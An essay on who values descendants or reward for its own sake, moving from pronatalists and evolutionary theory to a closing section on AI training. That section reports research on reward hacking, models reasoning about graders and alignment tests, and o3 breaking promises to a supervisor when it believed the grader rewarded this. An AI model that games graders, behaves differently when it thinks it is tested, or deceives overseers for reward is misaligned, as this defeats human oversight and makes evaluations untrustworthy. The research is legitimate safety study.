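Kevin Dolan, a father of six who organised NatalCon, gave an economic reason at the first conference. Investments depend on growth and growth depends on people, he said, so "we are sitting on the bubble of all bubbles", as Hot Air's *Wut?* (2024) quotes him. Malcolm Collins told the podcaster Stephan Livera that he began to care about birth rates at a venture capital firm in South Korea, when colleagues asked him where the economy would be in 50 or 100 years. If Korean women go on having 0.7 children each, 100 Koreans will have

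100 × (0.7 / 2)³ ≈ 4.3 great-grandchildren

The sum is right, but it assumes that the rate stays the same for three generations.

Critics doubt that such a decline would be a catastrophe. Karpf, in *Pronatalism*, accepts that a shrinking population might hurt share prices but objects that the stock market is not civilisation. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed the Collinses for Clearer Thinking's *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), pointed out that Japan had had years of falling population and flat share prices without a dark age. Malcolm replied that Japan can carry its debts only because the rest of the world still functions. Greenberg also cited the UN's projection that the world's population will reach 10.4 billion by 2100. The Collinses answered that a growing world total hides steep declines in the countries that produce most of its wealth. They may be right about the strain on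 pensions, but that strain would be much less serious than the collapse they predict.

Feminist critics object to any call for women to have babies for the economy. *Why pronatalism won't reverse birth-rate decline* (Otchere, 2026) argues that slower population growth is good for people and the planet, and that the powerful have long relied on women to produce workers, consumers and taxpayers. *'Progressive pronatalism' is an oxymoron* (Otchere, 2026) argues that protecting reproductive freedom means rejecting population growth as a political goal, even when its supporters are progressives. Simone Collins says that nobody who does not want children should have them. She and Malcolm warn that governments will start to force women if births don't recover voluntarily, citing restrictions on vasectomies in China as an early sign. The two sides disagree about what governments will do. A voluntary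 campaign could make coercion less likely, but it could also make it more acceptable.

Someone who wants more births for economic reasons should not care whose babies they are. Nor should someone who shares the worry Musk expressed in 2022, that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming". A man who wanted his own genes to become more common would have a reason to keep quiet, because if he persuaded other couples to have more children, his genes would make up a smaller share of the population.

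### The survival of a culture

The Collinses told Greenberg that they worried most about the loss of "future diversity and plurality". They fear a world with perhaps five dominant cultures, all hostile to outsiders. Malcolm describes a narrower concern in his profile on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He writes that he wants to preserve the kind of person drawn to effective altruism, because the movement's ideas lead its followers to have too few children to replace themselves.

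Other pronatalists are concerned with births in a particular political or ethnic group. The Austin Chronicle's *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town* (2023) reports that one conference speaker had called for the "permanent defeat of the left", and quotes Dolan as saying that pronatalist and eugenic positions are "very much aligned". The newspaper's *Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT's AT&T Center* (2025) names speakers whom critics accuse of promoting genetic selection and race science.

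Malcolm denies that his pronatalism is racist. He argues that, in rich countries, white Christians and Jews have best resisted falling birth rates, so someone who wanted them to dominate could let the decline continue. This is a reasonable defence of the Collinses, but not of the speakers who do want one group to win. When critics such as Mahdawi (2023), in *'Hipster eugenics'*, object to the couple's choice of embryos, Simone replies that she eliminates nobody and selects only from her own genetic pool. Malcolm nevertheless hopes for wider change. Mother Jones reported that, at a party before the 2025 conference, he told guests that a "right-wing subculture" would soon treat gene-edited embryos as normal.

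The pronatalist blogger extradeadjcb rejects maximizing descendants as a goal. *Breeding Our Way Out* treats Genghis Khan, who supposedly has 16 million living descendants, as the best possible result of that strategy. But the blogger argues that each of Khan's great-great-grandchildren received about a sixteenth of his genes, and that his descendants today live much as they would have without him. The blogger concludes that parents who care what their descendants are like should pay attention to what they teach their children and whom those children marry.

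This is a good argument for someone who wants descendants who resemble them. It would not persuade someone who wanted their genes copied, because 16 million people with a trace of the Khan's DNA can together carry far more of it than a few grandchildren do. People who want a culture to survive also weigh births very differently than Hamilton's rule would, since they gain as much from a stranger's child who joins the culture as from their own.

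### The Collins family

By April 2025 the Collinses had four children and Simone was pregnant with a fifth. In *I Want People to Have More Kids. Does That Make Me Far-Right?*, Malcolm hoped for at least seven and ideally as many as twelve. Simone needs a Caesarean for each birth and expects that surgeons will eventually have to remove her womb. She told The Guardian that if they had seven children by then, "that will be it", but if they had fewer, they would consider surrogacy, which Malcolm dislikes because it is expensive and "inegalitarian". They therefore have a limit, though a very high one, and some principles matter more to them than having an eighth child.

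The Collinses give up a good deal to have so many children. They barely heat their house in winter, plan to educate the children at home, and do not intend to pay for college. When The Guardian's interviewer said she had stopped at two because she could not afford to give more children a good life, Malcolm answered that people raise their standards as they earn more. Kaplan and colleagues explain small families similarly, and the Collinses deliberately do the opposite by spending less on each child. Some of the sacrifice falls on the children, as in Rob Bensinger's harsher test of a fitness maximizer. But the couple would deny that the children lose much, since they believe upbringing matters less than genes.

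The Collinses' frozen embryos are the most direct evidence on whether they value passing on their genes. They had 34 left in 2024 and planned to give away those they did not use. They had already given three to a lesbian couple in California. If one in three of the 34 led to a birth, the Collinses would have about 11 more genetic children, most of them raised by other people. Giving away embryos is an easy way to have more descendants, but it would do little for a couple who cared only about passing on their culture. They might instead dislike waste or want to help infertile people. Malcolm could have far more children by donating sperm, and there is no sign that he does.

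Malcolm's younger brother, also a pronatalist, is "in a competition" with him to have the most children. By Hamilton's rule, Malcolm should count a nephew as half a child and be pleased whenever his brother has another. The competition may well lead both men to have more children, but it suggests that winning is part of the appeal, as it was for Simon Watson.

Conservatives have criticised the couple for caring about quantity. The conservative think tank American Compass argues that pronatalism without the context of family becomes "a numbers game". But Malcolm told Greenberg that having many children does no good unless they grow up in a culture that will lead them to have children too. He uses the fitness of religious groups to mean "the number of surviving offspring they had that stayed in the same culture", whereas a biologist would also count the offspring who left.

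The couple have invented a religion to keep their descendants in such a culture. Malcolm calls it, half jokingly, "descendant worship". They tell their children that people millions of years from now may be like gods and watching over them. Around New Year the "Future Police" take away a favourite device, and the children get it back by writing down how they will improve the future. Children who think they can design a better culture may try, provided they record the results in a family "index" for the next generation. Malcolm says his children "exist to serve their descendants". The Collinses are trying to teach their children to want descendants, unlike a sperm donor, whose children will probably never learn that he wanted any.

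### Eight children for eleven generations

The family's best-known claim is a calculation. Malcolm told Greenberg that if he and Simone had eight children, and their descendants did the same for eleven generations, they would have "more descendants than there are people on Earth today". The number in the eleventh generation would be

8¹¹ = 8,589,934,592

The world had about eight billion people in 2023, so he was right. Ten generations would give only 1.07 billion. At 30 years per generation, reaching 8.6 billion would take more than three centuries.

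Mahdawi presents the calculation as the couple's hope for the world, but Malcolm said he uses it to argue that a few families with lasting cultures could solve the problem without everyone else joining in. He added that a world where everyone is alike is one of his main fears.

The genetic result is much smaller than the number of people suggests. Each descendant in the eleventh generation would carry, on average, (1/2)¹¹ = 1/2,048 of a founder's genome. The total is therefore

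8¹¹ × (1/2)¹¹ = 4¹¹ = 4,194,304

or about 4.2 million copies' worth of Malcolm's genome, and as much again of Simone's. That would still be an astonishing success, since a line with two children per couple gives 2¹¹ × (1/2)¹¹ = 1. But DNA passes down in large blocks, so most of the 8.6 billion would probably have inherited none of Malcolm's.

The calculation also assumes that descendants never marry each other, so the tenth generation alone would need more than a billion spouses from outside the family. When two descendants marry, they have eight children between them instead of eight each, so the family grows more slowly. If every descendant married another, the eleventh generation would contain 2 × 4¹¹ people, or about 8.4 million. The genetic total would be the same, because each parent of eight still passes on 8 × 1/2 = 4 genomes' worth. A person who wanted genes copied would therefore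 not mind if these marriages reduced the number of descendants by more than 99.9 per cent.

Marrying outsiders makes it harder to keep the culture, and people who leave it will probably have smaller families. The table assumes that those who leave never return, and that they and their descendants have two children each.

| Share of each generation that stays | Eleventh generation still in the culture | All descendants in that generation |
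|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 85% | 1.4 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 50% | 4.2 million | 12.6 million |
| 25% | 2,048 | About 70,000 |

Malcolm is right that a few families could be enough, but their descendants would have to stay in the group and keep having as many children for 330 years. Even the Amish have fewer than eight children per family, and some of those children leave. Hutterite families shrank by more than half within a few generations. The Collinses have so far tried their holidays on only a few small children.

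### Did evolutionary theory give them the goal?

Malcolm wanted a large family before he became a campaigner. Some of his ancestors had as many as 15 children, and he told Simone about his plans on their second date. His worry about South Korea's economy came from his work. He then paid a researcher to analyse survey data that Greenberg had collected, expecting to find that religious people had the most children. By his account, having more children was most strongly linked to an authoritarian hostility to outsiders, which he believes is partly heritable. He concluded that open-minded people were having too few children to avoid dying out, and said this finding had made him and Simone "such firebrands".

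Evolutionary reasoning seems to have given Malcolm a new justification for a wish he already had, and perhaps strengthened that wish. It may explain why he talks about the eleventh generation when his ancestors probably did not. Yet many people who know the same theory want only two children. The theory describes which traits spread, but it gives people no reason to want their own traits to spread unless they already care about something that would spread with them, such as a family, a set of beliefs or a name.

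Simone may be the better example of someone converted by an argument, because she had planned to be sterilised to have a career. She changed her mind after Malcolm promised that she would never have to give up anything she didn't want to, and then found that she liked spending time with her children. She now argues that a career's influence mostly ends at death, while children can carry on their parents' values or correct them. On that argument, descendants are a means of improving the world. She also told Greenberg that her third child had made her excited to have a fourth, and described the joy of watching them grow, as most parents do.

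## What predicts it: the human cases compared

Even the people who come closest to pursuing reproductive success seem to want something else as well. Simon Watson wanted a record, Xu Bo wanted heirs, and Simone Collins found that she enjoyed raising children. Economists and computer scientists have studied when natural selection should produce such mixed motives, and when it should produce minds that care only about descendants. Their work suggests what might set apart the few people who want very many descendants.

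### When selection should build in the criterion

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake when natural selection depends only on how many descendants they leave. They concluded that a creature that knew exactly how each choice affected its chances of leaving descendants would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving them. But a creature that misjudges these effects can do better if it also enjoys some of the things that usually lead to descendants.

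Their model contains a single choice. An animal can eat some food or leave it. It will go on to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it does not, since eating prevents starvation but getting the food may be dangerous. The animal has only rough impressions of p and q, and it uses the same rule to turn every impression into an estimate. Selection can adjust y, the pleasure the animal takes in eating, on a scale where reproducing is worth 1. The animal eats if

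y + its estimate of p > its estimate of q

In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal judges it perfectly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is a random number between 0 and 1, so it often refuses food it should eat. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best correction is y = 1/3. The table shows the animal's chance of reproducing with this pleasure, without it, and if the animal knows the true value of q.

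| What the animal wants | If it misjudges q | If it knows q |
|---|---|---|
| Only to reproduce | 50% | 55.6% |
| To reproduce, and to eat (y = 1/3) | 52.5% | 50% |

The pleasure helps the ignorant animal, but it makes the informed one eat even when getting the food isn't worth the danger.

Selection can adjust a pleasure far more easily than it could supply the missing knowledge. Mutations make some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and the animals that leave more descendants pass on their taste more widely. An animal that ate carrots for the sake of its descendants would have to know about vitamin A and everything it does in the body. It could not learn this from experience, because no individual has enough offspring to discover which nutrients lead to healthy births.

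Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing the relevant knowledge between evolution and the individual. Food has reliably helped people survive over thousands of generations, so selection can build in a taste for it, but only the individual knows where food is today. A person who enjoys food and knows where to find it uses both kinds of knowledge without understanding why food matters. Similarly, people seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, although they know nothing about those immune systems.

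However, both models explain why people want other things besides offspring better than they explain why most people don't want offspring for their own sake. The ignorant animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still wants to reproduce, and it would be less fit if it gave that goal no weight. In Rayo and Robson's main result, people likewise desire offspring along with other things, though Rayo and Robson note that one could rewrite the result in terms of actions and circumstances alone. Both models assume that a creature can represent reproductive success. If ancestral brains had no such concept, as Yudkowsky argues, selection could shape only the other desires.

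### Simulated birds that do better by wanting something else

Computer scientists have found the same pattern in simulations of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguish between the reward a program learns from and the fitness it achieves. They define the optimal reward as the one that produces the highest average fitness across all the environments the program might face. Fitness is itself a possible reward, so the optimal reward can never do worse than fitness, and they wanted to know when it does better.

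Singh and colleagues simulated a bird that lives on a grid of nine squares forming three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. Each worm it eats adds one to its fitness, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird learns how its world works and plans accordingly, but it can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked, so it goes on expecting food where it found food before. Singh and colleagues gave birds different rewards and counted the worms they ate in 10,000 steps.

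| What the bird finds rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly doing things it has not done recently, and also eating | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms usually got stuck and ate about one in its whole life. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

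A useful proxy must also have the right strength. An earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), reports an experiment in which only eating increased fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experiment tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for far longer, but those agents ate less.

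Enough foresight removes the advantage of wanting something other than the goal itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching a worm never required planning more than eight steps ahead, and birds that could plan at least that far did best when they wanted only worms. Birds that could not plan at all moved at random whatever their reward. Birds with abilities between these did better when they also wanted novelty, which sometimes helped as much as being able to plan two steps further.

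These researchers chose which rewards to test and judged the results themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to natural selection, in which agents inherit their parents' rewards with small mutations, learn during their lives, and die of hunger or old age. But even there, an agent can find food many times in its life. A person who wanted grandchildren might wait 50 years to learn whether a decision had worked, so our ancestors had even more reason than the bird to want something more immediate.

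Selection might not make people value reproductive success for its own sake, even if those who didn't came to have fewer descendants. Steven Pinker, quoted in the Nature Nurture Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, suggested that if birth-control pills had grown on trees in the Pleistocene, people might have evolved to find them as terrifying as venomous spiders. Such a fear would have protected fertility without anyone wanting descendants.

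### Four conditions for adopting the goal

This work suggests that a mind will hold reproductive success as a goal only if it has the concept, can see which actions lead to it, and gets feedback soon enough to correct its mistakes. People can also acquire goals during their lives, so it should matter whether they are rewarded for holding this one. Singh and colleagues describe a long-standing idea in psychology that may explain how this happens, which is that something neutral becomes rewarding if it repeatedly comes before a reward. A man whom people praise for each new child could come to want children even when nobody praises him. But desires acquired this way, unlike those built in by natural selection, usually fade unless the original reward sometimes returns.

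Most adults in rich countries have the concept of descendants, know that donating sperm leads to children, and could find out about a birth within a year, yet hardly any have adopted the goal. This suggests that the remaining condition, a reward for holding the goal, differs most between the people who adopt it and everyone else. It doesn't refute the models, because they describe the desires that selection would build over many generations. Someone who reads a biology book keeps the desires they already had and may use their new knowledge to satisfy them.

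### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists which of five tests the people in each case passed at least partly: taking the route to offspring that requires the fewest resources (cheap route), looking for new routes (search), giving up other pleasures (sacrifice), weighing relatives by relatedness (relatives), and having no stopping point (no limit).

| Case | What they mainly value | Concept they use | Who taught it | Reward for it | Cost per child | Stopping point | Tests passed |
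|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parents | Love and company | A child of their own | Family and custom | Joy of raising children | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | About two | Sacrifice |
| Watson and Meijer | A record; gratitude | Number of children | Nobody known | Attention, thanks and some money | Almost nothing | Unclear for Watson; Meijer mostly stopped | Cheap route, search |
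| Doctors who used their own sperm | Convenience, perhaps vanity | Unknown | Nobody known | A successful clinic | Almost nothing | Varied | Cheap route |
| Xu and Shigeta | Heirs and a very large family | Sons; a family that lasts | Unknown | Distinction | Up to $200,000 per birth, plus upbringing | None known | Search, no limit |
| Portuguese nobles | A title and estate in one line | The house | Parents and law | Rank and inheritance | Land or a dowry | An heir and some spares | None |
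| Chinese lineages | Offerings to ancestors | The male line | Parents and Confucian texts | Honour, and care in old age | Upbringing and a share of property | At least one son | None |
| Amish and Haredi couples | Obedience, belonging and their children | A commandment | Parents and clergy | Prestige and acceptance | Upbringing, with state help for Haredim | Often none | Sacrifice, no limit |
| Quiverfull couples | Blessings and more Christians | Children as arrows | Books, magazines and other believers | Approval from fellow believers | Upbringing | Left to God | Sacrifice, no limit |
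| The Collinses | Descendants who keep their culture | Descendants, genes and birth rates | Family example and their own research | Attention and a sense of purpose | IVF and a frugal upbringing | Seven to twelve | Sacrifice, and partly cheap route |

Nobody passed the test about relatives. Chinese families came closest by adopting brothers' sons, but they excluded sisters' sons, who are just as closely related. The cases therefore don't help predict who will value inclusive fitness. They can only suggest what leads people to have many children or want many descendants.

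### The candidate predictors, from strongest to weakest

The best-supported predictor is a culture that names large families as a goal and rewards people for having them. It is also the only candidate with good comparison groups. Catholics, Muslims and most Jews have scriptures similar to those of the Amish and Haredim, but many have small families where no community rewards large ones. The rise in births after the Georgian Patriarch's offer is better evidence of cause and effect than any interview with a sperm donor, even if the offer explains only part of the rise. However, culture predicts how many children people have much better than it predicts what they value. Hutterite families have shrunk, which suggests that their upbringing had not made them want descendants above all.

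Parental teaching is the second-best predictor, mostly because it is how children learn such a culture. But the weak link between the family sizes of Amish parents and their children suggests that it does little to explain why some people in a community have more children than others. Meijer's large, religious family is weak evidence for parental influence, because his seven siblings had the same parents and none is reported to have hundreds of children. Malcolm Collins and his brother are better evidence, since both want very large families.

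Concern for status or inheritance can lead people to want more children or fewer. Surrogacy clients who admire Musk want more children because they think a huge family is impressive. Portuguese nobles kept younger sons unmarried because dividing the estate would have lowered the family's standing. People who seek status should therefore have whatever number of children brings respect where they live. Having an estate to pass on gives people a reason to want an heir, but usually also a reason not to want many children.

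Fear of being forgotten explains Louis's behaviour quite well, but very few people with the same fear do what he did. Childlessness alone is an even weaker predictor, because many people choose it.

A cheap way to have children makes it possible to have hundreds, but most men with access to one do not use it. Fewer than one in 25,000 British men of suitable age became sperm donors at clinics in 2013. Low cost may still affect how visible an existing wish for many children becomes. If each birth had cost Watson $200,000, he would have had few children and nobody would have asked about his motives.

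The desire for sex now predicts almost nothing about who values reproductive success for its own sake, because nearly everyone has it and contraception separates it from births. It matters mainly as another possible motive for behaviour that seems to show a desire for children. When a sperm donor insists on sex, as some men on donation websites do, his donating is weaker evidence that he wants children.

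### People who know the theory best

Understanding natural selection doesn't seem to make people adopt reproductive success as a goal. If it did, evolutionary biologists and psychologists should be especially eager to have children. Pinker, who has explained the theory to millions of readers, chose not to have any. "If my genes don't like it, they can go jump in the lake," he wrote, in a line quoted in the Nature Nurture Nietzsche Newsletter. In a film transcript from the textbook publisher Macmillan, he says that he hasn't overcome human nature, because contraception just lets him satisfy some desires that evolved because they led to births, without having children.

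In the same film, the biologist Richard Dawkins, who popularised the idea of the selfish gene, says that people can defy their genes, though one might expect someone who understands the idea to be the last to do so. He thinks people can do this because selection gave them large brains for other purposes, and those brains also let them reject the goal of spreading their genes. Dawkins has one daughter. Edward O. Wilson, who founded sociobiology, and his wife adopted their only child, and William Hamilton, who discovered the rule for when selection favours helping relatives, had three daughters.

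Pinker explains why the theory so rarely changes what people want. Saying that genes have the goal of copying themselves is a metaphor for what selection does. People have their own goals, such as health, friends, lovers and children, and he warns against treating the genes' supposed goal as a person's deepest and truest motive. A man who learns where his love for his daughter came from gains no reason to care about genes instead of her.

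The strongest exception is Ronald Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and the mathematical theory of natural selection. He had eight children on a modest income. In a 1963 memoir, his colleagues Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather wrote that his large family expressed his genetic and evolutionary convictions. But Fisher was also a eugenicist who believed that civilisations decline when their ablest people have too few children. Like Malcolm Collins, he combined knowledge of evolution with a belief that people like him should have more descendants.

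Schools teach natural selection to millions of teenagers every year, and very few of the boys later become mass sperm donors, so knowing the theory clearly isn't enough to make someone adopt reproductive success as a goal. This is better evidence than the family sizes of half a dozen famous scientists, who are not a fair sample and may have small families because their careers take so long to establish. Knowing the theory might still have a small effect on people who already want a large family, but nobody seems to have measured that.

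### How choosing cases by their outcome misleads

All these comparisons have a serious weakness, because journalists, courts and researchers noticed most of these people for having so many children. Looking only at people with an unusual outcome can show what they have in common, but not whether it makes the outcome more likely.

Suppose a country has a million men, of whom 20 have more than 100 donor children each. A researcher interviews all 20 and finds that 16 of them, or 80 per cent, crave admiration. To tell whether craving admiration predicts having that many donor children, the researcher would also need to know how common it is among the men who were not interviewed.

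| | If 20% of all men crave admiration | If 80% of all men crave admiration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a man who craves it is a mass donor | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance that a man who does not is a mass donor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

If 80 per cent of men crave admiration, the trait doesn't predict who becomes a mass donor. If only 20 per cent do, men with the trait are 16 times as likely to become mass donors as men without it, so it could be a cause. Even then, only one in 12,500 men who crave admiration would become a mass donor.

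Publicity also skews which donors we know about. Suppose there are 100 mass donors and half of them crave admiration. If reporters find 40 of those 50, because such men give interviews and boast online, but only 10 of the other 50, then 80 per cent of the known donors will crave admiration. The craving may therefore seem more important than it is. Publicity led a court to stop Meijer from donating to new parents, so a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would have good reason to avoid reporters, and the best exceptions to premise 2 could be people nobody has heard of.

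The evidence about religious communities is better because it covers whole populations, including members who have few children. But people chose to study the Amish and Haredim because those groups are large and growing. Sects that asked just as much of parents, but most of whose children then left, would be harder to find. A survey of only the successful groups will therefore exaggerate how reliably a religious command to have children produces large families.

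### What a proper study would measure

An ordinary survey could estimate how many people say they want as many descendants as possible. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen adults said so, the true share would probably be below one in 1,000. But a survey would almost certainly miss people who act on such a wish. If one man in 50,000 is a mass donor, a random sample of 10,000 men would include an average of 0.2 mass donors.

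To study mass donors, researchers would need to start with a register. At least 85 men became mass donors through Dutch clinics. Researchers could compare them with donors from the same clinics who had only a few children, applicants the clinics rejected, and similar men who never applied. They would have to separate men who tried to have so many children from those whose clinics used their sperm more often than they knew. Including donors who attracted no publicity would make the sample less skewed toward publicized cases, but men who used private websites or false names would still be missing.

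Questioning men when they first apply and then following them for twenty years would be better still, because a man with 300 children may remember his original motive as grander, or kinder, than it was. At the first interview, researchers should record his religion, what his parents taught him, whether he has children, how much he cares about status, and what he knows about evolution. They should also ask whether he would count an adopted grandson, a nephew or an anonymous donor child as a descendant. His answers would help to distinguish a wish for family, a wish for a family line and a wish for copies of his genes.

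Real choices would be better evidence than stated motives. A sperm bank could let each donor choose between full payment and a smaller payment that allowed more families to use his sperm, within the legal limit. Some men might take less money because they wanted to help, so the bank could offer a second choice in which the extra families would otherwise use another donor. A man who only wanted to help would then have no reason to give up money so that they used his sperm instead. If the births were anonymous and he could never tell anyone about them, a wish for gratitude or admiration would not explain his choice either.

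Researchers should offer people these choices again after the rewards have gone. If a donor wants children because they bring him thanks, his interest should fade once nobody thanks him. People who leave a high-fertility church provide a similar test. Those who valued only obedience or prestige should soon want families about the size of their new neighbours'. Anyone who still gave up money and comfort for more descendants years after leaving would be much better evidence that a culture can teach people to value reproductive success for its own sake.

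## AI models that aim at their training reward

AI researchers can test whether a model aims at a high score by copying it, giving the two copies opposite beliefs about what earns that score, and comparing what they do. They can't run this test on people, for example to see whether a sperm donor would still donate if he expected no thanks. The results for models suggest that some aim at the score itself, at least in some settings.

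### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks many times, and a grader, usually a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If four attempts at a coding problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the two successful attempts more likely and the other two less likely.

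A model can score well in training without any representation of the score. A table of the right answers to every training question would get full marks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

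In 2022, several prominent writers expected reinforcement learning to produce systems that aim for reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a model but need not become its goal. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without the reward.

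Later evidence partly supports Turner. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a model for increasingly serious cheating and then gave it a chance to alter its own reward. The model did this in fewer than one in 500 trials. But one of Turner's reasons fits language models poorly. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if an agent has them, and Turner expected agents to acquire other goals first. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and cheating AI systems before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

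Once such thoughts occur, they can spread even if the grader ignores them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. For any trait that one can read off the answer itself,

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

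Suppose a model mentions the grader in 20 of every 100 answers and gets 16 of those 20 right, but only 34 of the other 80. If a training step makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely, the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20 per cent to

(16 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.8) / 100 = 22.4 per cent

The increase would be the same if mentioning the grader had not helped but had only accompanied another habit that did.

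Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model, which solved arithmetic problems after seeing a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how readily the model followed wrong suggestions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, developed the method with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

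### Models that reason about graders

AI models often score well without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Højmark and colleagues, the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Cheating alone is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model may have learned one particular shortcut as a habit. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can provide stronger evidence.

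In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 sometimes described a task as a test of alignment, and that this affected how often the model misbehaved. To find out how this arose, they tested versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. Over a period of training meant only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though that training included no alignment tests.

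OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines a broader behavior called "metagaming". This is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a tabletop player uses knowledge their character could not have. Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

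Safety training had very different effects in different tests. The table compares the late version of o3, before safety training, with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a coding task that is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Recording readings that exceed a permitted limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
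| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The fall in the second row may mean that o3 learned to report honestly for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

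A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student can wonder what the examiner will ask and still care about the subject. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of o3's training, and in one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied closely, misconduct was about as common at the end as at the start. In the essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The transcripts are hard to interpret, partly because in several tests o3 used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with evaluation or AI safety.

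Anthropic has looked for signs of such reasoning in its models' internal activity, so the evidence does not depend on what the models write. Højmark and colleagues summarize the results from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader even though neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence than a transcript because it suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

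### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model aims at reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. To test this, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as true. They could not just tell a model what the grader preferred, because capable models may recognize such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 recognized the test in one trial and wrote its code the way users wanted.

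For example, one copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the opposite. If R is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks,

gap = R(grader prefers double, leaders prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, leaders prefer double)

If one copy used them in 80 per cent of programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too.

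Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

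They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, again before safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed much less, so the later versions had not just become better at acting on anything they read.

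Choosing quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice about whether to be honest. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

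| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

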